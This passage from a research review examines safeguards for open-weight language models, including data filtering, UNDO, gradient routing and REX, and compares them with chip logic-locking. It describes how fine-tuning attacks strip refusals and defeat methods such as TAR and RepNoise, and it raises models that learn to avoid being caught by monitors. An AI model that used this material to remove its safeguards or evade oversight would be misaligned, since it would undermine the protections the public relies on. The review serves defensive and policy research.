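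This matters more as models gain search tools, since a model can then look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. Their argument is stronger for finding a fact than for applying it, because a capable model may save its user years of study in learning how to apply it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but for this reason recommends combining it with others.

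### Moving a model's behaviour into fresh weights

Filtering requires a new training run and a decision about every document. Lee and colleagues looked for a way to remove an ability from a model that already has it. They first applied an ordinary forgetting method, which only hides the ability, and then used distillation, training a second model from random weights to reproduce the first model's outputs. The second model relearned the ability far more slowly than the first, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. The ability remained hidden in the first model's weights, but distillation did not transfer it because the outputs did not reveal it.

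Distillation into random weights costs about as much as training again. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts afresh. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO matched perfect filtering on the language and arithmetic tasks with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

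The results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-weight model, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. These values shrink every weight by a quarter and add no noise. This damage erases nothing by itself, so any real removal has to happen during the repair. The model relearned the WMDP material more slowly, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.9%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

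### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that the developer deletes before release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined it. The refined method reserves a few of the model's internal units for the dangerous subject. Training on text labeled dangerous changes only those units. They are switched off when the model trains on text labeled harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

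This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change mainly those units. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, all of which would have stayed in the training data if a filter had missed the same text. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it.

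In a larger test with biology articles from Wikipedia, relearning took 350 steps, the same as after strict filtering. After RMU, it took 50. The largest of these models had only 254 million weights. Roland and colleagues apply the same principle to several subjects at once, using removable modules. In models with up to 5 billion weights, they found that one training run could approximate several separately filtered models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

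Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) try to do this with models that have already been trained. Their method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds new experts and trains the router to send dangerous text to them. Before release, it deletes those experts and then applies RMU to the rest of the model.

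The released model scores near chance on the WMDP questions, but much of the knowledge may only be hidden. On one model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. More than two thirds of the drop therefore came from RMU, which fine-tuning easily undoes.

Jin and colleagues report that REX keeps its effect through further training. On another model, Qwen3.5, the biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, while with RMU alone it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in the REX runs, the researchers put the new experts back during fine-tuning so they could absorb dangerous knowledge, then deleted them. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would resist fine-tuning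 by that person.

| Method | Absent from the released weights | Possibly still there |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What only the removed documents taught | What missed documents and related facts taught |
| Filtering with training against the removed documents | The same | Traces of the documents the model trained against |
| Distillation into random weights | What the old model's outputs did not reveal | What they did reveal |
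| UNDO | Some of what the old weights held, more with greater damage | The rest |
| Reserved units or modules | What only the deleted part held | What leaked into the rest |
| REX | What only the deleted experts held | Much of the original knowledge, hidden by RMU |

### How close filtering comes to a universal circuit

A universal circuit protects a chip design because the foundry receives the same netlist whatever the design is. Filtering aims at the same relation between the released weights and the removed documents. Let $S$ be the removed documents, $R$ the remaining ones and $\theta$ the weights. If training uses only $R$ and random choices, then

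$$I(S;\theta) \le I(S;R),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The weights can't reveal more about the removed documents than the remaining documents do. This holds against any attacker, whatever their computing power, as the proof for universal circuits does against a foundry without a working chip. No safeguard that starts from a fully trained model can offer it.

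For a universal circuit, though, the corresponding quantity is zero once the size of the design is public, whereas for filtering it is $I(S;R)$, which is certainly not zero, though nobody has measured it.

Filters meant to remove dangerous text from training data miss some of it. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Models can learn a lot from a little missed text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. It's unclear whether missed text is a bigger problem for larger models. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from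 the few examples a filter misses.

Even a perfect filter would leave related facts in the training data, and someone who understands ordinary virology can work out some of what a missing paper said. In contrast, seven entries of the eight-entry table that can compute any function of three bits reveal nothing about the eighth. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models, like people, can piece together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from documents that a filter had rightly approved.

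The removed material also exists elsewhere. A universal circuit can run whatever program is loaded into it, but the foundry doesn't have the chip designer's secret program. A filtered model can likewise be trained on whatever its owner chooses, and the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed came largely from the public web. The model can already process text and has learned a good deal of general biology, so teaching it the rest takes far less training than starting from nothing. Developers of biological models have relied on filtering despite this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the excluded data can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, but there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody knows how much protection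 the filtering gave.

Filtering has an advantage over a universal circuit, which does nothing until someone loads the key. A filtered model is useful without a key, so the developer doesn't have to hand one out and none can leak.

### Facts, hacking and deception

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for what they call propensities, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare information to be rude. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. In *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a model that had received safety training from the start could still easily be made to give harmful answers without retraining.

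A model that lacks some knowledge isn't necessarily harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with token filtering refused these about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary questions. They think this model only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. But the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

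The division between facts and propensities doesn't explain every result. Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked for whole fields of science but not for some niche scientific topics, and that one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that implementation details matter.

Hacking takes both knowledge and skill. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2%, and lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. The WMDP questions are multiple-choice and test facts, but finding a flaw in a program also takes the ability to read code, form a guess and test it. A model learns those skills from ordinary programming, and defenders need them as much as attackers do. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks from the training data, but removing the underlying skills would probably prevent the model from being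 good at programming.

Deception is even harder to leave out of training, because novels, news reports and court records are full of people misleading one another, and a model that couldn't represent a false belief would understand little of what people write. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out narrower material, such as stories about AI systems that turn against people, or texts that explain how researchers test and monitor models. They expect their results to carry over to this kind of filtering but did not test it. If it works, it might make a model less inclined to deceive, or less informed about how to avoid being caught, but the model would still be able to deceive.

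## Does the chip record predict the fate of model safeguards?

Chip designers repeatedly published locks that withstood every attack they had tried, and other researchers repeatedly found one they hadn't. Someone who expects the same to happen to safeguards in open-weight models could argue as follows:

1. Both kinds of protection face an attacker who holds the whole protected object, can work on copies of it without limit, and will still have it when better attacks appear.
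2. Designers justified most chip locks by their resistance to a list of known attacks, and most of those locks fell to attacks that were not on the list.
3. Developers justify today's model safeguards in the same way.
4. Most of today's safeguards will therefore fall to attacks outside their developers' tests.

This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion is only probable even if all the premises are true. It also depends on what counts as breaking a protection. A reasonable test for both fields is whether someone gets what the designer meant to protect, or something nearly as good, with a small fraction of the effort the designer claimed it would take.

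### How long chip locks lasted

The table lists eleven locks, each with an early attack that defeated its designers' main claim. Five of them (cyclic obfuscation, delay locking, SFLL, SRCLock and LUT-Lock) come from a list that Beerel and colleagues compiled in 2022. The SMT attack, which broke two of the five, uses a solver that can also handle quantities such as signal delays.

| Lock | What its designers relied on | What defeated it | Years |
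|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (2008) | Too many keys to try | Reading key bits one at a time (2012) | 4 |
| Interfering key gates (2012) | No input exposes a single key bit | SAT attack (2015) | 3 |
| SARLock (2016) | The SAT attack needs too many queries | AppSAT and bypass attacks (2017) | 1 |
| Anti-SAT (2016) | The SAT attack needs too many queries | Removal attack (2016) | under 1 |
| Cyclic obfuscation (2017) | Feedback loops mislead the SAT attack | CycSAT (2017) | under 1 |
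| Delay locking (2017) | The key also sets the timing of signals | SMT attack (2019) | 2 |
| SFLL-HD (2017) | Proofs against three kinds of attack | FALL (2018) | 1 |
| SRCLock (2018) | The SAT attack and CycSAT take too long | SMT attack (2019) | 1 |
| LUT-Lock (2018) | Lookup tables slow the solver | An attack in a paper on a successor (2019) | 1 |
| HPNN, for neural networks (2020) | A wrong key ruins accuracy | Queries to a working device (2024) | 4 |
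| SCONE (2025) | Extra inputs enlarge the search | Linear algebra on the netlist (2026) | 1 |

The last column gives the difference between calendar years. The median is one year, and none of the eight chip locks published since 2016 lasted more than two years. SCONE's defeat is the mildest because the attack removed the added protection without finding the key.

A table of broken locks shows how quickly attacks came, but estimating how often locks are broken requires a list that includes unbroken ones. Beerel and colleagues list ten locks from 2017 to 2021, and by early 2022 researchers had published attacks on five of them. Those five dated from 2017 or 2018, and the rest from 2019 or later. The obvious explanation is that researchers had not yet tried to break the newer ones. Patnaik and colleagues' work that year supports this, since nine of the 14 schemes they broke had no earlier published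 break. Beerel and colleagues also warn that a lock without a known attack may still be broken in future.

Lack of time may not fully explain why five locks survived, though. Three of the five were already two or three years old, which is longer than most of the broken locks had lasted. Four of the five hide the design in programmable logic, an approach that Beerel and colleagues relate to universal circuits, and the fifth, OneChaff, is the only lock on the list with a sound security definition. LUT-Lock also used programmable logic and was still broken, and Beerel and colleagues caution that resembling a universal circuit does not make a lock secure. But the pattern suggests that locks last longer when the factory receives less information about the design.

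Publication habits also distort the record. Failed attacks usually go unreported, so nobody knows which of the unbroken locks have withstood serious attempts. It is fair to say that most locks were broken if their designers had justified them by listing attacks they resisted. That description doesn't apply to Meerkat or universal circuits, whose theorems cover every attacker without a working chip. No later attack made without a chip can contradict those theorems, but a real attacker may have one.

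### Whether the two attackers are alike

Attackers are in a similar position in both fields, but their goal is easier to reach with a model. Some chip pirates need a circuit that is right on every input, and a designer can easily thwart them, as SARLock does. Nobody needs an exact copy of a language model's hidden ability, because the original ability is unreliable. Someone who recovers nine tenths of it has nearly everything they wanted. Preventing exact recovery, the goal chip designers found easiest to achieve, therefore doesn't help model developers. They have to prevent approximate recovery, which is how attackers defeated SARLock.

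Model developers also benefit because fine-tuning, unlike the SAT attack, gives the attacker no proof of success. This matters most for novices, the attackers developers worry about most. Experts could judge a retrained model's advice on virology but have less need of it, while a novice who needs the help can't easily tell whether the advice is good or confident nonsense.

An attacker who wants to restore what a developer filtered out also has to find suitable material and train on it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether collecting that material is a serious obstacle.

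Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars in computing. If an attack costs $50, a safeguard that makes it a hundred times harder raises the price to $5,000. That would stop a curious teenager and many petty criminals, but not an organised group. Raising the price to $1 million would require a safeguard that makes the attack 20,000 times harder. Because attackers can share the resulting file, the budget of the richest person willing to publish it matters more than the average person's budget.

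Making safeguards harder to remove can still be worthwhile, because it delays misuse and reduces it where attackers don't share their results. The chip record doesn't undermine developers who claim only this much, since EPIC's inventors also wanted to make piracy unprofitable and did not expect to make it impossible.

### Whether developers rely on lists of attacks

The evidence for TAR, SEAM and most related methods comes from tests against a chosen set of fine-tuning attacks, much as SFLL's inventors relied on the attacks they knew of. According to Casper and colleagues, each method that trains against simulated tampering covers only a small class of attacks. They add that researchers have mostly tested resistance to fine-tuning, although other changes to the weights can also weaken safeguards. They think training against more varied attacks might protect more broadly, but that methods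 applied to a finished model may have fundamental limits.

So far, the model safeguards have done worse than the argument predicts. SARLock still forces the ordinary SAT attack to make as many queries as SARLock's inventors calculated, and attackers had to find a different attack. RepNoise failed a rerun of its inventors' own test, and longer fine-tuning wore down most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tried. Outside researchers defeated RepNoise and TAR in the year both appeared. Attackers can therefore defeat many of today's safeguards without a new kind of attack.

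The premise that the case for a safeguard rests on a list of failed attacks doesn't hold for two groups of methods. Rosati and colleagues published the general attack on their own method of slowing training, so they never asked anyone to trust an incomplete list. The case for data filtering rests mainly on the fact that a model can't reveal information that neither its training data nor its user has supplied, rather than on such a list. Tests are still needed to measure how much the remaining data supplies.

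### Adversarial inputs and block ciphers

Defences against adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a model err, have a similar record to chip locks. For example, small changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a truck. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, but Zloczower and colleagues report that claims based on fixed attacks often fail against adaptive attacks, which people design with knowledge of the defence. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten ways of detecting such inputs in 2017, and Nasr and colleagues, who got past defences against jailbreaks in a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*. These attackers could choose only the model's inputs, while someone with open weights can also change the model, so this record is more likely to overstate the strength of open-weight safeguards than to understate it. One well-known defence that has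 survived is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs. It gives real but limited protection, mainly against changes of the kind and size used in training.

Block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size pieces, are the best counterexample to a pessimistic reading of the chip record. Beerel and colleagues note that today's durable ciphers also came out of a cycle of proposals, breaks and repairs. But cipher designers worked towards a precise definition of security, which logic locking lacked. Because everyone accepts the same test, designers can learn from a failed attack on one cipher when they design the next.

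A long series of breaks therefore does not rule out eventual success. Researchers have begun to develop common tests for model safeguards, such as TamperBench, but they have not agreed on how to define the resistance a developer should claim. A better definition can help only if the underlying safeguard is strong. Trained refusals do not rely on a secret key, so repeated repair can at most make them harder to remove. The cipher precedent is more encouraging for locked capabilities and filtered data, where the developer does withhold something.

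### Whether AI shortens the time to a break

Many of the attacks in the table ran in minutes or hours once someone had thought of them. Most of the years in the last column passed before a suitable person had the idea and wrote the code, and AI systems can now do part of that work. For example, Efe and colleagues' method of rewriting netlists with language models removes some of the labour of analysing a chip lock.

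Evidence from neighbouring fields supports the same conclusion. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. Models can also do some machine learning research. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the company's new model and three competitors scored between 30.5% and 36.8% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can train another model on its own. These results don't measure how fast AI can break a safeguard, but breaking one requires some of the same skills.

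Developers can use the same AI systems to attack their own safeguards before release, when a break only delays the release. Afterwards the advantage shifts to attackers, because a safeguard released in 2026 has to withstand the AI systems of 2028, which its developer could not test against and can't use to repair copies already downloaded. When outside groups already defeat a safeguard within months, AI can't save attackers much time. It may matter more there by reducing the skill an attacker needs, which would weaken the hope that making attacks harder will deter most people.

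### Forecasts for the four kinds of safeguard

The analogy gives different predictions for different safeguards because the chip locks most like them fared differently. The forecasts below run to the end of 2028 and are judgements, since there are too few cases to calculate reliable odds.

**Safeguards trained against fine-tuning.** TAR and PATCHER most resemble SARLock and Anti-SAT, because they were meant to raise the number of training steps an attack needs, as those locks were meant to raise the number of queries. When a new method of this kind is reported to resist thousands of steps, outside testers will very probably recover most of the harmful behaviour in a still useful model within a year of getting the weights. The method may still protect people who fine-tune without bad intent. This forecast would be wrong if such a safeguard left the model's general ability intact and held for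 two years against several independent groups, each free to choose its methods and use up to 1% of the model's original training compute.

SEAM makes a model fail when it is retrained. Its closest match among chip locks is SFLL, which left anyone who cut out the lock with a damaged circuit. The FALL attack avoided that damage by finding the key first. An attacker who faces SEAM needs only one way of training that avoids the collapse. Three attacks in SEAM's own tests came close, and independent testers will probably find one that succeeds within two years of trying seriously. This forecast is wrong if people who know exactly how SEAM works attack a large model in many different ways and every attempt ends in a harmless or a useless model. Methods that only slow training resemble a lock that slows the solver until someone finds a better encoding, and Rosati and colleagues' proof already supplies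 the equivalent of that encoding.

**Locked capabilities.** Password locks on skills have already been broken with a handful of demonstrations, as EPIC was with a modest number of queries. The tiered language model is a harder case. Its closest counterparts are the chip locks that have short keys and rest on no cryptographic assumption. If tiered models become common enough to attract attackers, someone will probably recover a locked skill without the key. Isolated private facts should stay locked longer. If developers give the key to thousands of users, it will probably leak before anyone recovers either a skill or a fact without it. A proof that finding the key is as hard as a well-studied cryptographic problem would count strongly against this forecast. So would a public challenge in which attackers with the locked model, after years of trying, do no better than people who start from a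 model that never had the skill.

**Data filtering** most closely resembles the universal circuit, though the match is loose because the remaining documents reveal something about the missing ones. Filtering will probably remain the most durable of the four safeguards for specialised knowledge found in few documents. Relearning and search tools will weaken it, and it will do little against skills, such as hacking, that models develop through ordinary training. The forecast is less certain for the largest models, since O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on much smaller ones. The forecast would be wrong if a large, strictly filtered model regained expert knowledge of the removed subject with about as little effort as it takes to remove an ordinary model's refusals.

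Search tools could make even a successful filter irrelevant. Experts search the web in their own field better than non-experts do, so a model that lacks background knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If models without that knowledge can search nearly as well as models with it, filtering will protect much less than experiments without search tools suggest.

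### How developers decide on releases now

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025 did not depend on the model's safeguards surviving. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

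Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

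This approach sensibly assumes that the safeguards will fail, but the test gets harder to pass as models improve. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Because open-weight models are so close behind closed ones, developers will soon have models that fail the same test, and will then have to withhold them or rely on a safeguard. Comparison with existing open models also has a weakness, because small additions from successive releases can add up to a large one.

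The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing. This is little evidence about strict filtering, because halving a dataset leaves the model plenty to learn from. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result may also mean that adding more biology data would not help an attacker much, at least not quickly.

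Few other developers had reported anything comparable by October 2025, when Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models. The developers of six families mentioned curating data for safety, but no developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, and only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with the weights. Developers may have done more than they documented.

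Thinking Machines has since adopted a similar policy for its Inkling models. Before releasing the first two in 2026, it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company calls removing dangerous knowledge through data curation "an active research question rather than an established solution". It plans to widen access in stages, starting with options such as monitored access through its own servers, so that defenders can prepare before it releases the weights.

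On 5 November 2026, the company released Inkling 2 Small on its own service and said it planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing was complete. A hosted-only period that short can catch a serious known problem, but it is much less likely to reveal a new kind of attack, since even Anti-SAT, one of the circuit obfuscation schemes broken soonest, lasted about three months.

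The UK's AI Security Institute published an overview of ways to manage these risks in 2025. Casper and colleagues say it covers data curation, tamper-resistant training, tampering tests, staged release and tracing models after release. It also discusses checking who customers are and withdrawing models that prove hazardous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release and criticises the habit of treating openness as a goal in itself when nobody has established how to do it safely.

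Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers, which would give them something like a chip designer's key. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and that communication between the two parts slows the model down. Running a fully encrypted model would reveal less, but current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models have.

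### The case for investing in tamper resistance

Even if most safeguards will be broken, better ones may still be worth paying for. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper that its writers say they produced in a day, argues that safeguards can still make tampering harder. It also argues that an AI system can't help with a catastrophe if it either lacks the necessary knowledge or reliably refuses to provide it, so progress on either reduces the risk. The paper's optimism needs discounting because its main example of a promising method, TAR, later did badly in independent tests.

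In the comments, one reader doubted that a developer's rules would hold while owners freely altered their models, and while AI agents searched the web and built other agents from parts of existing ones. Another worried that calling a method "promising" would make policymakers think researchers could perfect it in time, when nobody knows whether they can. The second point was accepted in the reply.

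Casper and colleagues favour work on tamper-resistant safeguards, though they acknowledge that companies have little incentive to develop them and that researchers take a considerable risk for a limited reward, because any safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point. They argue that several imperfect measures together can substantially reduce harm, and that visible safety efforts may prevent a backlash against open models.

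The chip record also suggests that money would probably be better spent on common definitions, outside testing and public challenges than on another defence that only its inventors have tested. Researchers produced dozens of locks before they had a sound definition of security, and independent attackers did more than the locks' inventors to show which ones were worth keeping. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and some even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Removing those obstacles would cost little and help reveal failed safeguards sooner.
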